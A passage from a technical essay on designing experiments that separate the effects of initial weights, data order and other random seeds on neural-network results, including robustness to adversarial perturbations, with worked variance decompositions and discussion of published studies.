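In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. Only its final layer, with about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights, started from random values. They trained the model with every combination of 25 initialisations of this layer and 25 data orders on each of three tasks, and 15 of each on a fourth, for a total of 2,100 training runs. They measured performance on validation data, without any attack.

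The table gives their standard deviations, multiplied by 100, and the last three columns are calculated from these. With two sources, subtracting the total effect of one from the total variance leaves the main effect of the other. The rows with fixed initial weights therefore give the main effect of initialisation, and those with a fixed data order give the main effect of data order.

| Task | SD, weights fixed | SD, order fixed | SD, both vary | Main effect of weights | Main effect of order | Remainder |
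|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| RTE (logical inference) | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0% | 27% | 73% |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two sources contribute comparably to the variance. This is true of their total effects, but most of the variance is due to neither source alone. Fixing the initial weights would remove only about a tenth of the variance on MRPC and almost none on SST. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded. They also rely on averages of standard deviations, which inflate the main effects, so the share due to neither source alone is probably larger than they suggest.

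The experiment can't show how much of the remainder is interaction, because Dodge and colleagues ran each combination only once. Any interaction is therefore mixed with rerun noise and any other randomness the two seeds didn't control. On the three smaller tasks, some runs failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common answer. If failure depends on a particular pairing of weights and data order, it would produce a large interaction.

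Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds were better than others by comparing the best seed with the worst. All eight comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. But the researchers chose these seeds after seeing the results. Even if all the seeds were equally good, the gap between the best and worst would usually be significant, with a p-value just under 0.01 for 25 seeds and about 0.02 for 15. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two seeds were equally good.) Five of the eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, which is roughly what chance would produce. The other three, for initial weights on MRPC and RTE and for data order on SST, are much smaller.

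Comparing tasks gives better evidence that initial weights have a main effect. The final layer had the same shape in all four tasks, so Dodge and colleagues could reuse the same initial weights in each. One initialisation was the best on CoLA and RTE, second best on MRPC and third best on SST, which would be surprising if every initialisation were equally good.

Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, using a smaller version of the model and far less data, on sentences from film reviews. The contributed standard deviation was 0.83 points for initial weights and 0.85 for data order, against an overall standard deviation of 0.97. Squaring the contributed figures and dividing by the overall variance gives total effects of about 73% and 77%. These add up to 150%, which suggests large interactions here too.

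The main drawback of a full factorial design is the number of runs it needs. Three sources with five draws each need 125 runs, as Pecher and colleagues note in their survey, and a fourth source would raise that to 625. Robustness experiments can use fewer training runs if one of the sources is the attack, because the experimenter can attack the same trained model many times. Five initialisations, five data orders and five attack seeds need 125 tests but only 25 training runs.

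### Nested designs

A nested design is a tree. The experimenter draws several training samples, trains several models on each, and attacks each model several times, with new draws at every branch:

```
training sample 1
    model 1:  attack run 1 = 46%,  attack run 2 = 48%
    model 2:  attack run 3 = 50%,  attack run 4 = 52%
training sample 2
    model 3:  attack run 5 = 52%,  attack run 6 = 54%
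    model 4:  attack run 7 = 56%,  attack run 8 = 58%
```

The total variance then splits into three parts:

Var(R) = variance between samples + variance between models trained on the same sample + variance between attacks on the same model

The parts add up to the total even when the sources interact, but each interaction is counted at the lowest level involved. The variance between samples is the main effect of the training sample. The variance between training seeds combines their main effect with their interaction with the sample. The variance between attacks is the total effect of the attack draws, including any tendency for attack results to vary more on some models than on others.

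The experimenter estimates these parts from the bottom of the tree upwards, dividing by one less than the number of results when calculating each variance. In the example, every pair of attacks on the same model differs by 2 points, which gives an attack variance of 2. The models average 47%, 51%, 53% and 57%, so the two models in each sample differ by 4 points, a variance of 8. Because each model's average comes from only two attacks, attack noise contributes 2/2 = 1 of this, leaving 7 for models. The samples average 49% and 55%, a variance of 18. Differences between the model averages contribute 8/2 = 4 of this, leaving 14 for samples.

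The training sample appears to matter most, but an estimate of its effect from only two samples is very unreliable. The eight scores can make the results look more precise than they are, because they come from just four models and two samples. Running more attacks on the same four models would give a more precise estimate of the attack variance, but no more evidence about the effect of the training sample.

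Nested designs suit robustness experiments because attacking a model usually takes much less compute than training it. But they can't show whether a given attack seed produces unusually strong attacks against every model. Testing that requires a crossed design, which uses every attack seed on every model.

### Lewontin's objection to dividing up variance

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that when causes interact, we can't say how much of the result is due to each. On this view, we can't say how much of the variance in the interacting 2 by 2 table is due to the initial weights. Lewontin was responding to claims about how much of human intelligence is due to genes and how much to environment. If two people lay bricks for a wall, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting each one's bricks. But when one worker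 only prepares mortar for the other's bricks, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is no sensible way to work out how much of the wall each of them built.

Analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting a variance into main effects and interactions, divides up the differences from the average instead of the result itself. Lewontin objected that this avoids the problem only by answering a different question, and that the answer depends on how common each draw is. In the 2 by 2 table, suppose initialisation A turns up in 90% of runs instead of half. Data order 1 then averages 42% and data order 2 averages 58%. The main effect of data order rises from 0 to 64, although the total variance is still 100 and the four robust accuracies are the same.

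He also pointed out that fixing a source can increase the variance. In the earlier example, one initialisation gave 50% with either data order and the other gave 40% or 60%. The variance is 50 across both initialisations, but 100 when the second is fixed. The Flan-T5 experiment may be a real example, since the standard deviation at one fixed setting was larger than when everything varied. The main effect is the expected fall in variance from fixing a source, averaged over its draws, so it doesn't guarantee a fall for the particular draw an experimenter fixes.

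How much this matters for random seeds depends on the purpose. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses which of several possible distributions of genes and environments an analysis should use. This choice is difficult for human populations, but it is obvious for seeds because the training script specifies the distribution of initial weights and shuffles, and the next team to run it will draw from the same one. Main and total effects are therefore reasonable predictions of how much results will vary when others repeat the experiment.

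Variance components don't predict what will happen under a different training scheme. Lewontin gave the example of a trait whose variation in a population is entirely genetic but which a simple change of environment could alter completely. Similarly, SGD seeds can contribute no variance on a problem where replacing SGD with another optimiser halves robust accuracy.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's argument because its examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. In genetics, the average yield of a plant variety is an effect, while the temperature it grew in is a factor. Taylor thinks this blurring hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same gap exists with random seeds. An experimenter may find that initialisation 12 gives consistently better results without learning which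 property of its weights is responsible. Seed numbers are only labels, so there is also no reason to expect initialisation 13 to give similar results.

### When changing one source at a time is enough

The most common way to test the sensitivity of any mathematical model is to start from a baseline and change one input at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved geometrically that this is inefficient. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of k inputs fill a k-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre only reaches points inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, this ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs and only 0.25% with ten, so, as Saltelli (2016) puts it, 99.75% of the combinations remain unexplored.

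The geometry doesn't apply directly to seeds, which have no centre and no distances between them, but the coverage is just as poor. With four sources and ten draws of each, changing one source at a time from a single baseline covers 37 of the 10,000 combinations. None of the 37 differs from the baseline in more than one source, so the design can't detect an interaction.

The argument for the smaller design is that 37 training runs are feasible and 10,000 are not. If the sources don't interact, the additional runs would add little information, because redrawing a source has the same effect at every baseline. The conditional variance from a single block then equals both the total effect and the main effect. Whether the 37-run design is good enough therefore depends on the size of the interactions, which the experimenter can check with some extra runs.

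The simplest check needs four runs, covering two draws of one source and two of another:

interaction contrast = R(A, 1) − R(A, 2) − R(B, 1) + R(B, 2)

If the effects are additive, they cancel, and the contrast is zero apart from rerun noise. The additive table gives 40 − 60 − 50 + 70 = 0, and the interacting one gives 40 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −40. A single contrast can be close to zero by luck, so the experimenter should repeat the check with new draws. For real seeds, where a new draw almost never repeats an old one, the average squared contrast divided by four estimates the interaction variance plus the variance of rerun noise. Subtracting the variance of same-seed reruns gives an estimate of the interaction variance.

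With many sources, it may be easier to check for interactions by comparing the sum of the total effects with the total variance. The experimenter estimates each total effect from several vary-one blocks and measures the total variance in a separate set of runs that redraw everything. If the two are about equal, the interactions are small. Rerun noise adds to every total effect and to the total variance, so the experimenter should subtract it from each before comparing them.

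If the variances from two or three vary-one blocks differ by more than chance would explain, the sources interact. But the sources can also interact when the variances agree. In the interacting table, redrawing the data order gives a variance of 100 with either initialisation, even though the better data order with one is the worse with the other. To detect such cases, the experimenter also has to use the same draws in each block and check that they keep the same ranking and the same gaps.

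Lewontin warned that a small measured interaction doesn't show that effects are additive in general, because a study that covers a narrow range of conditions tends to underestimate interactions. A check on one defence and one attack strength therefore doesn't show whether interactions are small for others. Under a very strong attack, for example, every model may score close to 0%, and the interactions will look small only because the scores hardly vary.

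## Redrawing the initial weights and the data order

Summers and Dinneen used a vary-one design to test the conventional view that training runs differ mainly because they start from different weights. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, with 100 models in each condition. The table gives the spread in clean accuracy and the share of test images on which two models from the same condition disagreed. The variances are the squares of the published standard deviations.

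| Redrawn in each run | SD of accuracy (points) | Variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 0.053 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 0.063 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 0.053 | 10.7% |
| Nothing, but with nondeterministic GPU software (cuDNN) | 0.22 | 0.048 | 10.5% |
| Sum of the four | | 0.217 | |
| All four together | 0.26 | 0.068 | 10.7% |
| All except the initial weights | 0.22 | 0.048 | 10.7% |

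The initial weights don't stand out from the other sources, and even rounding differences in the GPU software produce almost as much spread as all the sources together. The four variances add up to about 3.2 times the joint variance. Each one estimates a total effect, so on average each unit of the joint variance depends on 3.2 of the four sources. If the sources didn't interact, the ratio would be 1. Its margin of error with 100 runs per condition is roughly 0.5, so chance can't explain the gap.

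The last row gives a rough estimate of the main effect of the initial weights. Holding them fixed lowers the variance by about 28%, from 0.068 to 0.048, but the error bars are wide enough that the true reduction could be zero. The same calculation on cross-entropy loss, which Summers and Dinneen also recorded, gives a slightly negative estimate.

Each condition held the other sources at a single setting, so these variances are conditional on that setting. Summers and Dinneen repeated some of the experiments with two other seeds for the held sources and reached the same general conclusions. They also found the same pattern in a small language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.20 when they redrew the initial weights, 0.19 when they redrew the random choices in dropout and similar operations, and 0.18 when they redrew both.

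Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the predictions of several language models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Redrawing only the data order or only the initial weights gave most of the improvement in loss that they got from redrawing both.

### Changing one weight by one bit

To explain the equal spreads, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce as much variation. They changed one weight in the first layer to the next value that a 32-bit number can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. In the pair of runs they describe, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points.

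They then trained 100 models, altering a different randomly chosen weight each time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Replacing every initial weight had given 0.23 points and 10.7%.

If training amplifies small differences until they reach a limit, that would explain why changing one bit matters almost as much as drawing a new set of weights. Suppose the gap between two runs starts at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and doubles every 20 steps until it reaches 1, where it stops growing because both networks are fitting the same data. It reaches that limit after 31 doublings, or 620 steps, while a gap that starts at 0.5 takes 20 steps. Summers and Dinneen's runs lasted about 49,000 steps, so both gaps would have been at the limit for almost all of training, and the difference between the final models would not depend on the size of the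 first change. In a much shorter run, the smaller gap might still be growing when training stopped.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the distance between the weights of diverging networks did not grow exponentially over real training. The argument holds as long as this distance reaches its limit well before training ends.

In the extreme case, redrawing any one source would give an unrelated result. Each source would have a total effect equal to the entire variance and a main effect of zero, as in the interacting 2 by 2 table, so the variances of four sources would sum to four times the joint variance. The observed 3.2 is not far below four.

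Some models don't amplify small changes. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear classifiers on the same images, the one-bit change altered no test predictions. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.03 points when they redrew the initial weights and 0.10 when they redrew everything, so the initial weights accounted for about a tenth of the variance. Adding one fully connected hidden layer brought the instability back.

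A small network that classifies handwritten digits fell in between. Its standard deviation was 0.035 points after one-bit changes and 0.047 after redrawing all the initial weights, so the one-bit changes produced a little over half as much variance. Experimenters can therefore separate the sources in some set-ups by redrawing one at a time, and they can check whether this works in their own set-up with little extra work by including a condition with a one-bit change.

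That condition needs reruns that otherwise match exactly. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) adds a useful check to the ordinary same-seed rerun. In its experiments, a scaling factor k disturbed training only through rounding. Values of k that differed by a factor of two gave matching results, as they should, because multiplying a binary number by two causes no rounding.

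### An image generator whose sources differ

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a different pattern in SiT-B/2, a network that turns random noise into pictures. Each training step mixes fresh noise into the training images, which adds another source of randomness. The researchers trained 24 or 25 networks per condition and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each.

They scored each set by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the generated images and from real ones. A lower score means the two collections are more alike. FID measures image quality, not robustness. The average here was 34.7, and the table gives the spread between networks after averaging each network's ten scores.

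| Redrawn in each run | SD of FID | Variance | Share of joint variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 0.336 | 0.113 | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 0.086 | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 0.049 | 25% |
| Sum of the three | | 0.248 | 129% |
| All three together | 0.438 | 0.192 | 100% |
| Nothing (same-seed reruns) | 0.047 | 0.002 | 1% |

Dufour and colleagues report shares of 77%, 67% and 51%, but these are ratios of standard deviations, which don't sum to 100% even when the sources' effects are additive. They also rank training noise first among the three sources. With so few runs, the gap between training noise and initial weights could easily be due to chance, and the gap between training noise and data order is borderline. The ranking held on a second measure of image quality, but that measure used the same trained networks, so it isn't independent evidence.

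The ratio of 1.29 is also too imprecise to show that the sources interact. Dufour and colleagues provide better evidence with a factorial experiment that combined 10 initialisations with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. If some initialisations were simply better, they would rank roughly the same in every pairing, but the average correlation between rankings was only 0.36. The best initialisation overall came first in 5 of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in 8. The pairings had almost no consistent ranking across initialisations.

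Treating these rank correlations as ordinary correlations gives a rough split of the variance. A little over a third comes from the main effect of the initial weights, about 1% from that of the pairing, and most of the rest from their interaction. On this estimate, redrawing the initial weights should produce nearly all of the variance, but the table shows 45%. The initial weights may have mattered unusually little with the single pairing that Dufour and colleagues held fixed for the table.

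The same-seed reruns differ most from the 2021 result. Rounding alone produced 72% of the joint variance in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, but only about 1% here. The networks' weights typically ended up 5–6% apart, and one was 33% away, but their scores hardly differed. Much of the 0.047 probably comes from the random choice of generated images, which alone would give averages of ten scores a standard deviation of about 0.04.

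One possible explanation is that the generator's training is more stable. Dufour and colleagues scored a running average of each network's weights over training, which may also have smoothed out small differences. They don't report how far apart networks with different initial weights ended up, so it's hard to judge whether 5–6% is close.

The choice of score probably also matters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 counts 10,000 separate answers. If two classifiers disagree on 10.7% of them and each disagreement is like a coin flip, chance alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of up to 0.23 points, which is about what Summers and Dinneen saw. Any source that changes which borderline images a network gets right would produce that spread, even if the networks were almost equally accurate on the wider population of images. Jordan (2023) proved in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect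 to Test Sets* that test-set scores vary more, on average, than accuracy on that wider population. FID compares whole collections of images, so many differences between individual images can cancel out.

Doing the same-seed reruns first can save a lot of training, because the single-source conditions are only worth running if those reruns vary much less than runs in which every source is redrawn.

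### Finding when a source has its effect

The data order is thousands of successive draws, and some may matter more than others. A branching experiment can show when they have their effect:

1. Train a model to time t, then save its weights, the optimiser's state and the position of every random stream.
2. Continue from that point several times, each time with a new data order for the rest of training and the same draws of every other source.
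3. Measure the variance of robust accuracy across these branches.
4. Repeat for several values of t and several separately trained starting runs, and average the variances for each t.

The average variance, V(t), falls towards zero as t approaches the end of training, because fewer draws remain. The drop from V(t₁) to V(t₂) is the variance due to the data order between those two times. For example, suppose V is 6 when the branches separate at the start, 5 at epoch 50 and 1 at epoch 250 of 300. The data order then accounts for 1 unit of variance in the first 50 epochs, 4 in the next 200 and 1 in the last 50. Branching late also takes little compute, because all the branches share the first part of training.

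Summers and Dinneen ran an experiment of this kind on clean accuracy, training models identically for a number of epochs before letting a source vary. When the source began to vary after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final spread was nearly as large as when it varied from the beginning. Starting the variation later reduced the spread only gradually. All the branches shared their initial weights and first 50 epochs, so these together had little influence on the final accuracy. This supports the low estimate of the initial weights' main effect.

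Kwok and colleagues got a result that at first seems to contradict this. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied the network at time t, perturbed one copy once, and trained both with identical random draws from then on. They then measured the loss barrier between the two final networks, which is the highest rise in training loss along the straight line between their weights. A large barrier means the networks have settled in different valleys of the loss.

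At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, a barrier appeared only if the disturbance was about 10% of the size of the initial weights.

Summers and Dinneen kept the new source of randomness on for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. The outcomes of the two experiments also differ, because networks in the same valley can still classify enough individual images differently to change accuracy. The first moments of training may therefore determine which valley a network ends up in, while later draws still determine many of its answers. Neither group attacked the branches, so it is unclear whether robust accuracy is settled early, like the valley, or late, like clean accuracy.

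Training choices also change how long the unstable phase lasts. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start all made training more stable. No combination they tried removed the instability at initialisation. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, though longer pretraining made some language models less stable when fine-tuned. A branching result from one training scheme therefore may not hold under another.

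### Behaviour on shifted data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) redrew the initial weights and data order separately and measured behaviour outside the training distribution. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but bad nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

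For each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), Li and colleagues trained models with every pairing of five initialisations and three data orders. Every model scored at least 99% on ordinary validation strings. On the test strings, where they counted the nesting rule as correct, 24% of models scored zero and 10% scored at least 90%. To compare the two sources fairly, they used only three of the initialisations, matching the number of data orders, and measured the range of scores when one source varied. In a plurality of cases the range was at least 10 points, and the largest range for each source was over 90. The distribution of ranges looked similar for the two sources.

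A measure of ordinary accuracy would have missed all of this variation. The result doesn't show that the initial weights and data order contribute equally on their own, because each range includes interactions and the outcome may depend mostly on the combination of the two. Li and colleagues have released all 270 models, so anyone could estimate the main effects from the existing grids without training more models.

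The size of the seed effect also depended on the training scheme. One-layer models trained with weight decay learned the counting rule with every seed. Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer models followed a cruder rule on the test strings, based only on the first bracket. The task is artificial, since the training data gave the models no reason to prefer nesting, and a model that scored zero had still learned a rule that worked on the training strings.

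### Robustness to attack

A limited search found no adversarial-training studies that redraw the initial weights and the data order separately, though some may exist. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* varied the initial weights and found that the models' weak spots moved, but did not compare this with the effect of varying the data order. The other available results come from experiments that changed the whole seed at once.

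Le and Cao trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits with different seeds and no special defence. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. When the verifier allowed changes of up to ε = 0.007, it certified an average of 54.3% of the inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. That standard deviation depends a lot on the choice of ε. The average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a model that tolerated changes just 0.001 larger than the average model did would score about 30 points higher.

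Even so, the differences seem to come from the models rather than the choice of test images. When Le and Cao split the test images into two halves, the models that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. Jordan found almost no such correlation in the clean accuracy of ordinary classifiers. This contrast is a good reason not to assume that the equal spreads Summers and Dinneen found would also appear in certified robustness. On Le and Cao's second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so the choice of test images mattered much more.

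Changing the whole seed can also reverse which of two defences scores better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences meant to stop people fine-tuning a downloadable model for harmful uses. The table gives the harmful score after an attacker fine-tunes the model for 20 epochs. A lower score is better.

| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | SD |
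|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |

The paper's main results used only the first seed, the one where RepNoise looks better. The same reversal happened in a second attack with a different learning rate. The comparison didn't separate the sources of randomness, so the instability could come from training the defence, the attacker's fine-tuning or the combination of the two.

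Suppose a team responds to a result like this by redrawing only the initial weights, and robust accuracy still varies by 15 points. That spread would show that the outcome is sensitive to changes in the initial weights, but not that some initial weights reliably give more robust models than others. Changing the last bit of one weight might produce the same spread, and that would not be evidence that the bit's value makes the model robust.

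To test that, the team has to reuse the weights. It could train ten models from different initial weights, then take the initial weights of the most robust model and train from them again with ten new data orders. For comparison, it would train from ten fresh initialisations with the same ten orders. The team has to exclude the original run from the comparison because it chose that run for its high score. If the models trained from the reused weights are still clearly more robust, those weights give an advantage. If they aren't, the first model may still be robust, but the team can't expect to get another like it by starting from the same weights.

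## Replacing the initialisation scheme or the optimiser

The claim that a model is robust because of SGD, or because of its initialisation scheme, implies that some alternative would have made it less robust. Changing only the seed can't test this, so the experimenter has to train some models with the original optimiser or scheme and others with the alternative. Both groups need several runs, because random variation between runs can hide or reverse the difference between them.

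A model with two weights, a and b, can show the problem. Its prediction is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 5, so any weights with 2a + b = 5 fit perfectly. An attacker who can move the inputs a distance ε can change the prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, so a longer vector makes the model less robust. With small steps, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2, 1) until the model fits, while sign gradient descent moves them in the direction (1, 1).

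| Starting weights | Gradient descent ends at | Squared length | Sign gradient descent ends at | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5.00 | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.56 |
| (1, −2) | (3, −1) | 10.00 | (2.67, −0.33) | 7.22 |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | 10.00 | (0.67, 3.67) | 13.89 |

Gradient descent gives the more robust model from two of the starting points, but sign gradient descent does better from (1, −2). If a scheme produces (1, −2) and (−1, 2) equally often, gradient descent is slightly better on average, at 10.00 against 10.56, but sign gradient descent could easily do better in a single pair of runs. The initialisation scheme matters much more here than the optimiser, because starting every run from zero roughly halves both averages.

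Using the same starting weights for both optimisers, as in the table, makes the comparison more precise. The experimenter can also pair two initialisation schemes that use normal distributions differing only in standard deviation, by drawing one set of standard normal numbers and multiplying it by each standard deviation. But if training is unstable, the paired runs soon drift apart and the pairing helps less.

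### Larger initial weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied how the size of the initial weights affects robustness, mainly in graph networks. They derived a limit on how far an attack of size ε can move a network's output. For an ordinary network it is

largest change in output ≤ ε × product over all layers of (2^t × ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) × ‖W*‖)

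where t is the number of epochs of gradient descent, W₀ is a layer's initial weights, and W* is the layer's weights at the optimum that training approaches. ‖W‖, the norm, is the most that a layer's weights can magnify a change in its input.

Two facts explain the formula. A change in the input passes through every layer, so the network can magnify it by at most the product of the layers' norms. If the learning rate is small enough, each gradient descent step can at most double the distance between the current weights and W*, so t steps can multiply it by at most 2^t.

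The bound grows with the initial norm and the number of epochs. Ennadir and colleagues infer that larger initial weights and longer training make a model more vulnerable, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove lower robustness. Suppose a one-layer network with norm 1 starts at the optimum. Gradient descent never changes its weights, so its robustness stays the same. Yet the bound rises from 3ε at the start to 3,072ε after ten epochs, even though an attacker can never cause a change larger than ε.

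The bound also depends on the scale of the output, which can change without changing the model's answers. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by ten raises a bound of this kind tenfold, but the same class still gets the highest score for every input, so accuracy under attack stays the same.

The theory gives a different answer if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Ennadir and colleagues show that in this case the influence of the initial weights shrinks with every epoch. The loss of a neural network normally isn't strongly convex, so experiments are needed to find out whether the initial weights still matter at the end of training.

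Ennadir and colleagues ran their main experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations. A two-layer graph network classified the papers, and the attacker could add or remove links, up to 10–40% of the number in the graph. Each setting was run ten times with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Attacks lowered accuracy more when the initial weights were drawn from a wider normal distribution. For the two largest attack budgets, the difference between the widths was 5–15 points. Scaling up two other schemes, uniform and orthogonal initialisation, had the same effect.

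The abstract reports gaps of up to 50% between initialisation schemes, and the text mentions a gap of around 60% for an ordinary network that classifies handwritten digits. The four schemes in that experiment gave similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy under attack. With ten runs per setting, seeds are unlikely to have caused so large a gap. However, the 60% gap is between the best and worst schemes at one attack strength, so it doesn't show how much a typical change of scheme would matter.

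The prediction about longer training also held in part. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. A scheme that helps the network learn faster would reach this decline sooner, so two networks trained with different schemes for the same number of epochs might differ in robustness only because one was further along in training.

### When depth reverses the comparison

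An initialisation scheme can also have a different effect in a deeper network. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, compared LeCun and He initialisation, two standard schemes that draw weights from bell curves of different widths. They measured perturbation stability, the average change in a network's output when its input moves to a random point within a small distance. Despite the name, a higher value means the network is less stable.

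He initialisation gives the weights twice the variance of LeCun initialisation. In the networks Zhu and colleagues studied, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, which removes about half of the signal at every layer. He initialisation's larger variance makes up for this loss, but under LeCun initialisation each extra layer multiplies their bound by about 0.71. They conclude that depth helps robustness under LeCun initialisation and hurts it under He initialisation.

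According to the formula for their bound, this reversal also depends on the network's width. The table evaluates the formula for images of 784 pixels and ten classes. Only the ratios between the values are meaningful, because the formula omits a constant factor.

| Units per layer | LeCun, 5 layers | LeCun, 10 layers | He, 5 layers | He, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 13 |
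| 6,000 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With 6,000 units per layer, doubling the depth halves the bound under LeCun initialisation and triples it under He initialisation. With 1,000 units, doubling the depth raises the bound under both schemes, and with 100,000 it leaves the bound unchanged under He initialisation.

These are again upper bounds. They apply to random changes rather than attacks, and they assume lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. Shrinking the output can improve the measure without making the model harder to fool, because the gaps between the class scores shrink too. Still, the result is a good reason to compare initialisation schemes at more than one depth and width.

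### Removing the noise from SGD

The claim that SGD makes a model robust could mean that the noise from its small batches makes it robust. Full-batch gradient descent is the natural comparison because it uses the same update rule without the noise. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping et al., 2021) adds an explicit penalty to full-batch training to replace the noise's regularising effect and match SGD's clean accuracy.

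Models with equal clean accuracy may still differ in robustness. Attacking the two sets of models would test this, but the penalty might itself change robustness. A better experiment would train models with and without the noise, and with and without the penalty, in all four combinations.

### Changing the update rule

In 2023, the usual alternatives to SGD were Adam and RMSProp, which rescale steps in similar ways. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared all three on seven image datasets, with three runs of each, in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They trained the models without any defence and chose each learning rate by its clean validation accuracy.

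Each cell of the table lists the averages for SGD, Adam and RMSProp in that order. Accuracy under perturbation is the mean of the accuracies under random noise, an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under perturbation (%) | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
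| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 78.0 / 65.6 / 63.5 | 3.8 / 5.8 / 6.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 78.0 / 67.6 / 71.3 | 3.8 / 8.1 / 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 63.2 / 57.7 / 56.5 | 26.8 / 28.7 / 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 / 85.4 / 85.2 | 55.7 / 45.3 / 47.6 | 40.4 / 41.9 / 41.7 |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 69.1 / 65.6 / 65.4 | 22.7 / 30.5 / 28.3 |
| Caltech101 | 86.0 / 88.1 / 88.4 | 71.4 / 55.0 / 53.2 | 18.5 / 26.2 / 45.8 |
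| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 67.6 / 58.9 / 58.0 | 24.0 / 28.6 / 27.1 |

Clean accuracy hardly depends on the optimiser, but SGD has the highest accuracy under perturbation on all seven datasets. Three runs give only weak evidence on any one dataset. However, if the optimisers were equally robust, SGD would come first on all seven by chance only about one time in 2,000.

On Caltech101, Adam and RMSProp have similar averages but are weak against different perturbations. Random noise cut Adam's accuracy to 39%, compared with 72% for RMSProp and 78% for SGD. Under the ℓ∞ attack, accuracy was 46% for Adam, 24% for RMSProp and 52% for SGD. A claim that one optimiser is more robust than another should therefore specify the kind of perturbation.

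Ma and colleagues also tried SGD with momentum, which combines each gradient with earlier ones, and judged the results similar to those of plain SGD. But on Imagenette, momentum raised accuracy under a weak ℓ∞ attack from 47% to 56%, a bigger change than the difference between SGD and Adam. On Caltech101, it lowered accuracy under the same attack from 48% to 44%, slightly below Adam's. They kept the learning rate the same, but momentum at the strength they used makes the effective steps about ten times larger, so the step size may have caused some of these changes.

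### The weight-norm explanation

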